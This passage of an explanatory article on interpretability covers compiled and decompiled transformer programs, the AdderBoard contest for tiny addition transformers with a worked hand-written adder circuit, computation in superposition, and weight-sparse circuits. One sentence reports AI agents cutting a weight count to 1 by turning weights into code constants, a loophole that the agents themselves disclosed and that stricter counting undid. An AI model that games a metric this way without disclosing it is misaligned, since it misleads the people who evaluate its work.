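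Sah compiled circuits for adding, subtracting and multiplying into two models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B. On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, Granite answered 99.17% correctly and Qwen answered 100%. Training small add-ons to the same models on 12,800 examples instead gave 42.2% for Granite and 61.7% for Qwen.

*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes related projects that put a processor and a file system into Qwen models. LM2 itself compiles the calculations of a small trained network into a larger model. Like copying weights, this doesn't require knowing what algorithm the small network learned.

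### Does training find the same program?

A compiled transformer is a how-possibly explanation, because it proves only that a transformer of a certain design and size could use its mechanism. In several cases, researchers have checked whether trained transformers use the same mechanism.

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, giving each the number of layers and heads that the task's RASP program required. The best transformer for each task reached between 96% and 100% accuracy, so the sizes derived from the programs were sufficient. But the attention patterns fully matched the program on only one task, counting how often each token occurs in an input with a start token. In sequence reversal, one head matched the program perfectly, while another seemed to find the sequence's length differently.

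The sorting program needs two layers, but transformers with one layer did about as well. Their heads spread their attention fairly evenly over the whole input. They had apparently learned to count how often each token occurs and to work out the sorted sequence from the counts, which is feasible when there are only a few possible tokens. When the researchers rewarded attention patterns like the programs' during training, transformers learned them. The three transformers trained this way, including one for sorting, were more than 99% accurate.

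Shaw and colleagues looked more closely at why this happens, using three programs for parity. Two of them pass the result along from left to right, as in the table above. One of these finds the neighboring position by its absolute number and the other by its relative distance. The third program counts all the 1s in a single step and looks up whether the count is odd. All three are always right when compiled. The researchers then removed every part of each program that made no difference on training sequences of up to 20 digits, and tested what was left on sequences of 21 to 40 digits:

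| Program | What the training data leave unspecified | Long sequences with at most 20 ones | Sequences with more than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, absolute positions | Positions beyond the training length | Fails | Fails |
| Left to right, relative positions | Nothing that matters | Works | Works |
| Count and look up | Counts above 20 | Works | Fails |

They also trained the MLP layers to imitate each step of a program, while compiling the remaining weights, and these networks failed in the same places as the reduced programs. When they trained whole transformers on only inputs and answers, the resulting models resembled the third program. They handled some longer sequences but failed on sequences with more 1s than they had seen in training. The third program needs the fewest layers but not the fewest rules, since its reduced version has 31 and the relative left-to-right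 version has 7. Ordinary training also failed to find a solution that works on SCAN's difficult test sets, even with 256 layers to read the command and another 256 to produce the actions.

These failures resemble the program's failures, but they don't show that the trained transformers count and look up. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) objects more generally that a compiled program contains whatever its author wrote, not what the trained model does. The study therefore built its description of a small transformer directly from the trained weights. That description was still incomplete, since it used three attention heads, while ACDC kept six and the transformer used all eight to varying degrees.

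Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled weights more directly, by putting them into a trained network in place of the part they are supposed to explain. This would be a substitution test, but Tracr compiles whole transformers and would need changes to compile single parts. Sah's circuits do run inside pretrained models, but they add a new way to do arithmetic rather than replace the existing one, so their accuracy is no evidence about how the original model adds numbers.

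## Recovering programs from trained transformers

A compiler starts from a program and can choose whatever weights are convenient. Going from trained weights back to a program is harder, because the variables have no labels and there may be no short program to find. A useful program has to be short enough to read and still agree with the network. Anyone can write a network out literally as code, but the result is no easier to understand than the weights. For one four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the literal version has 16,201,616 lines.

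To turn a trained transformer into a program, researchers have trained a second network to do the translation, restricted the transformer so that it is easy to translate, or translated an ordinary transformer literally and then simplified the result.

### Training a decompiler on compiled models

A decompiler turns weights back into code. Training one requires many examples of weights paired with the correct program, but almost no trained transformer comes with one. Tracr can supply these pairs by compiling as many randomly generated RASP programs as needed into transformer weights. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) used such compiled models to train a network that recovers whole programs.

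The decompiler is itself a transformer, which reads the weight matrices and writes the program piece by piece. After training on about 550,000 pairs, its results depended heavily on what counts as success:

| Measure, when the decompiler writes the whole program unaided | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| The program compiles | 91% |
| It gives the same outputs as the original program | 73% |
| It is identical to the original program | 26% |

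The strictest measure is too harsh because the same program can be written in different ways. Two lines that don't depend on each other can go in either order, and "the absolute value of x" means the same as "x if positive, otherwise 0" when x is a count. But the 73% may be too generous, because programs with the same outputs can work differently, as the two XOR networks did. The share of programs with the right mechanism is probably between the two figures.

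These results may not carry over to trained transformers, whose weights are much less tidy than Tracr's. The decompiler also had roughly 1,000 times as many weights as the models it could decompile. A more basic problem is that it was trained only on networks that run RASP programs, so it will produce a program even for a network that doesn't run one.

Training the decompiler on more realistic weights might help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) converts compiled models into transformers with more realistic weights, much as InterpBench does, but each example in the decompiler's training set would require its own training run. General-purpose language models can also read weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two of them translated a game-playing network into Python, but a language model had also written that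 network.

### Transformers that turn into code

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen changed the transformer instead. Its residual stream consists of separate named variables, as in Tracr's models. Each attention head uses a learned matching rule to choose a position, then copies one variable from it, and each MLP layer acts as a lookup table. All-or-nothing choices are hard to train directly, so each head at first reads a mixture of variables, which gradually sharpens until only one remains. A script can then convert the trained network into a Python program.

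The program performs the same steps as the finished network, so the two are guaranteed to match internally. However, Friedman and colleagues reported that their transformers struggled to learn on longer inputs and that the programs could be complicated and hard to follow.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these models on nine tasks. Earlier evaluations had counted the share of correct output tokens. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right, and for some tasks the difference was enormous:

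| Task (best model) | Correct tokens | Correct whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Adding with hints about digit order | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Adding numbers of one or two digits | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Even a perfect score on whole answers can be misleading. The histogram task is to replace each value with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. One program got every test sequence right, but given seven 4s it answers 6 at every position. The error is visible in the code, which counts to seven correctly but has a list of possible answers that stops at 6, because no training example needed a 7. Random tests are unlikely to catch this, since seven values drawn at random from six symbols are all the same only once in 46,656 times.

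Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the model from five random starting points. Each new model answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. Testing could also have exposed the wrong answer, but reading the program explained it and suggested the fix.

Their programs for ranking values by frequency were much harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program gives 4, 4, 1. It correctly counts four 4s, but this count then lowers the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so 4 takes second place as well. Lee and colleagues traced this error. Although they could run, edit and search the complete code, they did not work out the whole ranking algorithm, which takes up more than 2,000 lines.

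Sharpening the mixtures can also make a good network much less accurate. At one point in training, an addition model got 90.50% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.16%. The program exactly describes the sharpened network, but not the more accurate network from before sharpening.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, restricted the transformer further to get shorter programs. Its variables are single numbers, its heads only copy numbers, and each small group of neurons usually takes two inputs. After training, the researchers test whether each head follows a simple rule, such as copying from a fixed distance back or finding the largest recent value. For the neurons, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud and colleagues, 2024) had already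 used symbolic regression in a fully automatic method for turning simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, into Python. That method first converts the networks' internal values into whole numbers.

### Simplifying an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small transformers of a standard design, trained in the usual way. Their method has three steps:

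1. **Rewrite the network literally.** Every path that information can take through the attention heads becomes a variable in a dialect of RASP. Multiplying the weights along each path gives tables indexed by token or position, like those for induction heads. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the network's normalization.
2. **Remove what doesn't matter.** Training switches off as many variables as possible, replacing them with constants, while keeping the outputs close to the network's.
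3. **Simplify what is left.** Where possible, ready-made operations such as "attend to the same token" replace the trained tables and MLP layers. The method makes the other tables sparser and pushes their entries toward whole numbers.

The researchers accept a program if it gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs, with every output token counting. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and compared them with the programs on inputs of up to 150. Success depended largely on whether the network itself could handle the longer inputs:

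| Tasks | Network handles longer inputs | Program recovered | Network fails on longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (strings that follow fixed rules) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The program with 16,201,616 lines shrank to three. It counts how often each letter occurs and chooses the letter with the highest count.

### A five-line program for sorting

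One of the networks sorts a list of distinct numbers. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, it writes 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end token, one at a time. It has one layer and one attention head, and the recovered program has five lines (with the variables renamed here):

```
scores = select(q=token, k=token, op=table)
mix = aggregate(s=scores, v=token)
choice = element_wise_op(mix)
logits = project(inp=choice, op=(inp==out))
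answer = softmax(logits)
```

The first line looks up a score for each pair of tokens, with the current token as the query. The score is highest for numbers slightly above the current one and falls as the numbers get larger. The second line mixes the tokens according to these scores. The third line picks the number that dominates the mixture, or the end token if none does. The last two lines turn that choice into a prediction.

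A simple formula can stand in for the trained table. Suppose a number k above the current number q scores 20 − (k − q), everything else scores 0, and the separator counts as q = 0. The program then runs like this:

| Current token | Mixture | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | 4: 99.1%, 9: 0.7%, 10: 0.2% | 4 |
| 4 | 9: 73%, 10: 27%, 15: 0.2% | 9 |
| 9 | 10: 99.3%, 15: 0.7% | 10 |
| 10 | 15: nearly 100% | 15 |
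| 15 | 4, 9, 10 and 15: 20% each, start token and separator: 10% each | End |

This algorithm differs from Tracr's sorting program, which counts how many numbers are smaller than each one. The network outputs its answer one number at a time, so it only needs to find the next number up.

The recovered program agrees with the network on 90% of lists, only just enough to pass, down from 95% before the final simplification. The network sorts at least 97.8% of lists correctly at every length tested, so most of the disagreements are mistakes by the program. But a mistake at any step makes the whole answer wrong, so for a list of 50 numbers, a 90% success rate corresponds to an error rate of only about 0.2% per step, if errors are independent.

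The five lines also leave out the contents of the table, which has more than 22,000 entries, and the workings of the MLP layer in the third line. No ready-made operation could replace either one. Huang and colleagues worked out what the MLP layer does by looking at sample inputs and outputs. To pass the hand-writing test, someone would have to replace the table and the MLP layer with formulas like the one above and measure the agreement again.

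In the recovered programs, ready-made operations replaced 34% of the attention tables, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the MLP operations. One program, which copies a list that has no repeated tokens, needs no trained tables. It is the induction circuit, and it agrees with its network on 94% of inputs. An automatic method found this circuit in trained weights and rewrote its tables in a form that a person could have written.

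### Does a matching program count as understanding?

A search can find a program that fits a model's behavior without anyone knowing why it fits. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write Python programs that predict where attention heads in other language models attend. It scored each program by its overlap with the real attention, which is the sum of the smaller of the two values at each token divided by the sum of the larger. If a head puts 80% of its attention on one token and 20% on another, and the program puts everything on the first, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best program for each head averaged 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama-3B.

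For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That seems plausible, since many heads mostly attend to the first token. But it also means that a program can score well on a head without capturing what is particular to that head.

They therefore ran substitution tests, using the programs' attention patterns in place of the real ones but keeping the trained weights that determine what each head copies. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% after only 5–10% of the heads were replaced. But in TinyLlama, another of the models, removing heads did no more harm than replacing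 them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone, so the success of the first replacements in that model is weak evidence for the programs.

Huang and colleagues have a better case for their programs because their search starts from an exact translation of the network, so every remaining line corresponds to particular weights. To check whether the results were stable, they trained ten sorting networks from different random starting points and recovered a program from each. The ten networks gave only two distinct programs, and the tables in the programs had an average correlation of 0.96. Agreement was lower for copying a list backward, where nine networks gave four programs and the correlation was 0.67.

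The failures also support the method, since finding a short program for every network would prove little. But a failure doesn't show that no short program exists. The researchers recovered programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but not for depth 3, even though the depth-3 network was always right. The linear replacement for normalization had failed in that network. In the successful cases, the constants that replace the removed parts are trained to imitate the network, so they may hide some of what the program leaves out.

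The most convincing programs are those that nobody would have written from the task alone. A person checking whether brackets balance would give opening and closing brackets equal weight, but the network for depth 2 weights them unequally and corrects for this later. For the task of copying lists in which no pair of neighboring tokens repeats, Huang and colleagues recovered programs from two stages of the same training run. The earlier program compares the current and previous tokens separately and adds the scores, while the later one first combines three neighboring tokens into a single variable. The network was almost perfect at both stages, so its outputs did not reveal the change in algorithm.

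## Adding ten-digit numbers with very few weights

In 2026 a public contest called AdderBoard invited people to make the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. Entrants could write the weights by hand or train them, so the contest collected both kinds of network for the same task. Entrants did not have to show that the two kinds worked in the same way.

### The contest

Dimitris Papailiopoulos started the contest after giving two AI coding agents the same prompt, which asked for the smallest transformer they could train to do this addition with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 weights and Codex one with 1,644. People had written adders by hand before the contest. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* praises one by Ben Newhouse that does long-hand addition.

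An entry must contain at least one self-attention layer and write its answer one token at a time, reading each new token back in as input. The code that runs it must also work with any other transformer, so the code can't pair up digits or track carries. The test consists of 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases, such as the longest possible chains of carries. The edge cases matter because random sums rarely contain long chains. A carry that passes through five columns in a row, each adding up to 9, should turn up in only about one in five sets of 10,000 random sums.

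The contest lists trained and hand-coded networks separately. Entrants can train a network with any learning algorithm that isn't specific to addition, or set the weights without training for the hand-coded list. In an April 2026 copy of the lists, the hand-coded record was 10 weights and the trained record was 62, both with 100% accuracy. That copy omits a trained network with 57 weights that Zarechnev (2026) reported in *MicroAdder* in March.

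In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* a design with 5 weights, and put the previous record at 10 under strict counting, or a disputed 6. The new design was produced in eight minutes by an AI agent working only from the rules. It got all 10,010 test sums right.

"Hand-coded" therefore doesn't always mean that a person worked out the weights. At least seven of the 21 hand-coded entries in the April copy list an AI model among their tools. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes AI agents that write calculators into weights and attach them to language models.

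### An adder written by hand

An adder has to line up matching digits, add them, and pass on the carry. Several hand-coded entries do this with a position code that repeats every 11 tokens, ReLU neurons that detect the carry, and a parabolic output. The following circuit uses the same three ideas with easy-to-follow numbers.

The digits come in reverse order, ones first, because carries travel in that order. The first number takes up positions 0 to 9, the plus sign position 10, the second number positions 11 to 20, and the equals sign position 21. The answer starts at position 22. Both signs have the value 0.

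**Lining up the digits.** Position p has the code (cos(2πp/11), sin(2πp/11)), like a clock with 11 hours. Digits in the same column are 11 tokens apart, so they have the same code. When the network is about to write a column's digit, its current position has the code of the previous column. One attention head rotates its query forward by one hour and attends equally to the two digits of the current column. The other head doesn't rotate its query, so it attends to the two digits of the previous column and the digit the network has just written for that column.

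The attention score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the codes. A match scores 100 and the nearest other position scores 84, so after the softmax each match gets about eight million times as much attention as its neighbors.

**Detecting the carry.** Let s be the sum of the two digits in the current column. Let t be the sum of the two digits in the previous column, minus the digit written there. If the previous column produced no carry, t is 0, or −1 if that column received a carry itself. If it did produce one, t is 10 or 9. So t/10 is always within 0.1 of the carry, and the network can compute

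v = s + t/10

The value v = 2A + 0.3B − 0.2z is a weighted sum of numbers the network already has, where A and B are the averages from the two heads and z is the digit just written. In the ones column, the second head attends only to the plus and equals signs, so t is 0.

If the column's total, including the carry, is 9 or less, v is at most 9. If the total is 10 or more, v is at least 9.9. Two ReLU neurons make a step between these values:

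r = v − 20 ReLU(v − 9.2) + 20 ReLU(v − 9.7)

The two ReLU terms add up to 0 when v is 9 or less and to −10 when v is 9.9 or more. The result, r, is within 0.1 of the right digit.

**Choosing the digit.** The output layer gives each digit d the score 2dr − d². For r = 7, digit 7 scores 49, and digits 6 and 8 both score 48. The digit closest to r always scores highest, as does the closest match among the memory addresses on a parabola in Tzamos's transformer. An output layer can only take weighted sums of its inputs, and this formula is one, with weights of 2d on r and −d² on a constant 1. Without the −d² term, 9 would score highest for every positive r.

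For 653 + 49, the circuit computes:

| Column | s | t | v | r | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 6 + 0 = 6 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7 |
| Thousands | 0 | 6 − 7 = −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The tens digits, 5 and 4, add up to 9, so there is a carry into the hundreds column only if the ones column also produced one. The network wrote 0 in the tens column, so the total there must have been 10, and a 1 carries into the hundreds column. The remaining columns are all 0, so the answer is 702.

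### What counts as a weight

This circuit has ten digit values and 20 output weights, 2d and −d² for each digit. One line of code can generate all 30 numbers by counting from 0 to 9. AdderBoard counts each shared weight only once, so a design that builds its tables from one or two numbers can have a very low count. The code that builds the network still contains the knowledge that the weights should form a parabola.

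Fixed position codes aren't included in the weight count. The count for the circuit above therefore leaves out the number 11, although that number depends on the exact layout of the prompt and is mostly responsible for lining up the digits. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, calculated that a one-layer transformer with no position information can get at most 0.13% of five-digit sums right. Using 11 also limits the circuit to ten-digit numbers, because in longer ones the first and twelfth columns would have the same code. *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder*, another entry, also omits support for longer numbers.

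The same network can have very different weight counts depending on what is counted. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* counts 95 weights in one hand-written network by including every nonzero number. Ignoring the weights that only copy a value leaves 36, which is the network's count on the contest's list, and reusing the digit values for the possible answers leaves 28. A later version in *TinyAdder* gets down to 9, which pushes the rules, according to a comment in the code.

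In the session after the 5-weight design, Ganesan's AI agents cut the count to 1 in two and a half minutes by turning four weights into constants in the Python code. The agents pointed out this loophole themselves, and under stricter counting the total went back to 5. A rival contest has stricter rules from the start. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, it also counts frozen weights and most stored tables, though it still counts shared weights only once.

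The counts therefore don't reliably show how simple a mechanism is, and comparing the hand-coded and trained records can mislead. Zarechnev compared his 57-weight trained network with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 weights and concluded that training needs about 1.43 times as many weights. The ratio would be 5.7 if he had used the 10-weight record. Much of that difference comes from how far the designers went in sharing and generating weights.

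### A different method with the same answers

Papailiopoulos calls a hand-coded entry a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find the same weights. The 36-weight network illustrates this well because it adds correctly without computing a carry.

The network reads the digits in their usual order and treats each number as a whole. One attention head weights the digits by powers of ten using ALiBi, a standard position method in which attention falls off exponentially with distance. The network keeps a running total of both numbers and subtracts the value of the digits it has already written. At each step it picks the largest digit that fits into what is left. For 653 + 49, the total is 702, so it writes 7 for the hundreds. That leaves 2, so it writes 0 for the tens and 2 for the ones.

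This method needs double precision to hold an 11-digit total in one number, because 32-bit numbers are accurate to only about seven digits. The author doubts that training could find these weights. Almost nobody trains networks in double precision, and the very large output scores would probably make training unstable. The column-by-column circuit seems easier to learn.

### How trained networks add

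Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analyzed a one-layer transformer trained on five-digit sums. They found that it splits the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and uses different algorithms for different positions. The subtasks include detecting carries and detecting columns that add up to 9, which pass on a carry only if they receive one. They also found a rare kind of sum on which the network has a high loss, and explained why.

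In *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, Carlsmith trained a small transformer to add in different number bases. The column sum transferred to a new base, but the threshold for the carry did not. This fits the hand-written circuit, where s is the same in any base but the step near 10 works only for decimal numbers.

The trained contest entries are small enough to describe almost completely. Zarechnev's 57-weight network stores the digits 0 to 9 as evenly spaced points on a 69° arc. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* shows how his earlier 67-weight version uses such an arc. The network's single attention head averages the points for two corresponding digits, and the height of the average indicates their sum. Two neurons then detect whether the sum reaches 10. This design seems to need both neurons, since a version with one got only 60% of tokens right.

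The pizza algorithm for modular addition also begins by averaging points on a circle, and here too the average moves toward the center as the two digits get further apart. For 4 and 5 the average is almost on the arc, but for 0 and 9, which have the same sum, it is 18% closer to the center. The hand-written circuit puts the digits on a straight line, so it doesn't have this distortion.

Otherwise the two designs look very similar. Both line up digits by rotating a query, add them by averaging, and use two neurons for the carry. But this is weak evidence that training finds the same designs people write by hand, because Zarechnev built in much of the similarity. He chose the arc, and training set only its radius, starting point and spacing. He also fixed the position code in advance and borrowed the rotation from a hand-coded entry. Training also relied on a special mix of examples, 80% of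 which were rich in carries early on. With this mix and a smoother way of phasing out the carry-rich examples, a 74-weight version succeeded from all three random starting points. A similar network had previously succeeded from about one in ten.

It is also unclear how the 57-weight network handles long chains of carries. Zarechnev first explains that a one-layer network can't pass carries along through its earlier outputs and has to work them out from the input digits. Later he says that reusing weights produced a different mechanism, which does pass carries along through the answer. The first explanation can't be right for every one-layer network, because the previous output is available when the digits are reversed, and the hand-written circuit uses it.

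Changing a digit the network has already written could settle the question. In 653 + 49 = 702, if the 0 in the tens place is changed to a 9 just before the network writes the hundreds digit, the hand-written circuit gets t = 9 − 9 = 0 and writes 6 instead of 7. A network that works out carries from the input digits alone would still write 7.

It is not unusual for such a small network to leave a basic question open. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes work at the Alignment Research Center on tiny networks trained for simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but failed to understand it fully.

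### Comparing the two kinds of adder inside

Nobody seems to have compared a hand-coded AdderBoard entry with a trained one in detail, but two comparisons outside the contest come close.

Cho and colleagues proved by construction that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can add very long numbers. They give every digit in the same column the same position number instead of using a repeating position code. If each token's vector has d entries, the construction handles numbers of up to 2^k − 2 digits, where k is (d − 17)/2, rounded down. For example, vectors with 25 entries are enough to add 14-digit numbers.

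They then trained a transformer of the same shape on sums of up to five digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. The patterns closely resembled the ones they had written. To write the 7 in 702, one head should attend to the 6 and the 0 in the hundreds column, and the other to the 5, the 4 and the answer digit 0 in the tens column. The circuit described earlier attends to the same digits.

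This internal match has limits. Both networks received the column numbers as part of the input, so the trained one didn't have to learn how to line up the digits. The comparison also covers only where the heads attend, so the trained network could still combine the digits differently in its neurons. Cho and colleagues did not put their hand-written weights into the trained network to check.

Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* compares hand-written weights with trained ones, in a network that uses a short convolution instead of attention. The hand-written version adds the digits in a column to those in the two columns to its right, using weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. For 27 + 58, the tens column gives 7 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.5, and rounding down gives the correct digit, 8. A trained network with 181 weights learned nearly equal weights for the two digits in each column,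 and its weights for the three columns were roughly in the ratio 100:10:1.

The construction fails when a carry must pass through two columns that each add up to 9. For 999 + 1, the thousands column gets 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, which rounds down to 0 instead of 1. Liu expected 99.5% accuracy, but that seems to be the accuracy per digit. About 3.6% of random ten-digit pairs contain such a chain, so about 96% of whole answers would be right, too few to qualify for AdderBoard. The trained network has a second convolution, which lets it use columns further back, but Liu shows the learned weights only for the first.

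## Superposition and circuits in language models

In the hand-written adder, two neurons detect the carry and do nothing else, so whoever sets their weights only has to think about carries. But many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a layer stores or computes more features than it has neurons or dimensions by having features share them.

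Two dimensions can store three features if their directions are 120° apart. The network recovers each feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. When one feature is on, its dot product is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. When two are on, each gives only 0.5, so the scheme works best if features are rarely on together.

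When features share dimensions, it is hard to write one feature's weights separately, because the writer has to know about everything else that uses those dimensions to set any weight correctly. For example, turning the first feature's direction 60° toward the second's would make the second feature read 0.5 whenever the first is on.

### 4,950 ANDs from 1,000 neurons

Neurons can also share computations. The AND of two inputs is 1 only if both are on. With 100 inputs there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and the obvious hand-written network computes the AND of each pair with a separate neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1).

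Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to manage with far fewer neurons if only a few inputs are on at a time:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1, and set its other weights to 0.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it fires only when at least two of its inputs are on.
3. To read "a AND b", average the neurons connected to both a and b.

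Suppose there are 1,000 neurons, and each has a 10% chance of being connected to any given input. About ten neurons then serve each pair. If a, b and one other input are on, each of these neurons outputs 1, or 2 if it is also connected to the third input, so the average is about 1.1. If a and two other inputs are on but b is off, the average is about 0.2. (There is roughly a one in five chance that some pair has no neuron at all, in which case the writer can draw the weights again.)

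A neuron connected to ten inputs helps compute 45 ANDs. The weight from each input contributes to nine of them and adds noise to the other 36.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed error, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. They extended the method to inputs that are already in superposition and to deep networks, which need extra layers to stop errors from building up. They also proved that all the ANDs can be read from a wide enough layer of random weights, so being able to read a quantity from a layer is weak evidence that the network uses it.

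### What training finds instead

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on this task with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons. Every neuron had a substantial weight from every input, so the network hadn't learned the sparse construction. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern.

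For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes, depending on the signs of their two weights. Ignoring the other inputs, and with a bias of 0.05, the classes output:

| Class of neuron | Both inputs off | Only a on | Only b on | Both inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Only a's weight positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only b's weight positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
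| Both weights negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Combined reading** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combined reading adds the first and last classes, subtracts the middle two and multiplies by 4. The other inputs add noise, which mostly averages out because every neuron contributes to every answer.

With three inputs on, these values give a simple rule. A neuron outputs 0.35 if all three active inputs have positive weights, and 0 otherwise. This makes it possible to calculate the errors of an idealized version of the trained circuit and compare them with those of the sparse construction described above (the multiplier becomes 3.8, to allow for the third input):

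| Inputs on in the pair | Right answer | Sparse construction, mean ± standard deviation | Trained circuit, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.10 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| One | 0 | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.06 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.11 |

The trained circuit does better than the sparse construction when at least one of the pair is on, and worse when neither is. For any given input, neither is on in 4,656 of the 4,950 pairs. Newgas weighted the training so that the three cases (both on, one on, neither on) counted equally. If every pair had counted equally, the sparse construction would have the smaller total error with these read-outs, so the result may depend partly on the weighting.

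Newgas estimated that with s inputs on and d neurons, the variance of the error is roughly proportional to s²/d in the trained circuit and to s/(√d log² m) in the sparse construction, where m is the number of inputs. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore halves the typical error in the trained circuit but cuts it by only about 30% in the sparse one. The estimate relies on approximations that Newgas did not prove. Training penalized large weights, which favors spreading a computation over many neurons.

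The network used the dense circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each pair a separate neuron. When ten or more inputs were on and neurons were scarce, it tended to use cruder solutions, such as outputting about 0.4(a + b).

Someone could write the dense circuit by hand, tossing a weighted coin to set each of the 100,000 weights in the first layer. The network would do the task by the same method as the trained one, but the individual weights wouldn't match. Its first layer would also fail a substitution test, because the trained read-out layer depends on exactly which weights are positive. In superposition, a short description of a part can be correct without being enough to write a replacement for it.

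### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this kind of sharing. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. A node in a circuit is a neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, an automatic search kept as few nodes as possible while the model still did the task well, and froze the others at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar overall loss.

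One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works like this:

1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's value as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark.
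3. The head copies the second neuron's value, and its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

This circuit is simple enough to write by hand with round numbers. If the opening mark scores 10 and 19 other tokens score 0, the mark gets 99.9% of the attention. Copying a value of 1 or −1 then gives about 0.999 or −0.999. In the trained model, 41 edges connect the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are outside this circuit.

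Gao and colleagues found that the circuit could do the task when everything else was frozen, and that removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance. The head's query seemed to be the same everywhere, so they replaced it with a constant and measured the effect on all kinds of code from the training data. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output altogether, so the constant preserved about 82% of the head's contribution.

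Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is high enough for two. Extra tokens lower the average, so a long nested list should make the circuit fail. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give 0.04, less than a single bracket among ten. As predicted, the full model failed to close long nested lists properly. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

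The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the leading ones. They chose three circuits for close study because these looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

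A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time in weight-sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

### Circuits that pruning can create

A small circuit that does a task may not be the one the model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the method on small models trained on simple stories. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then found four problems:

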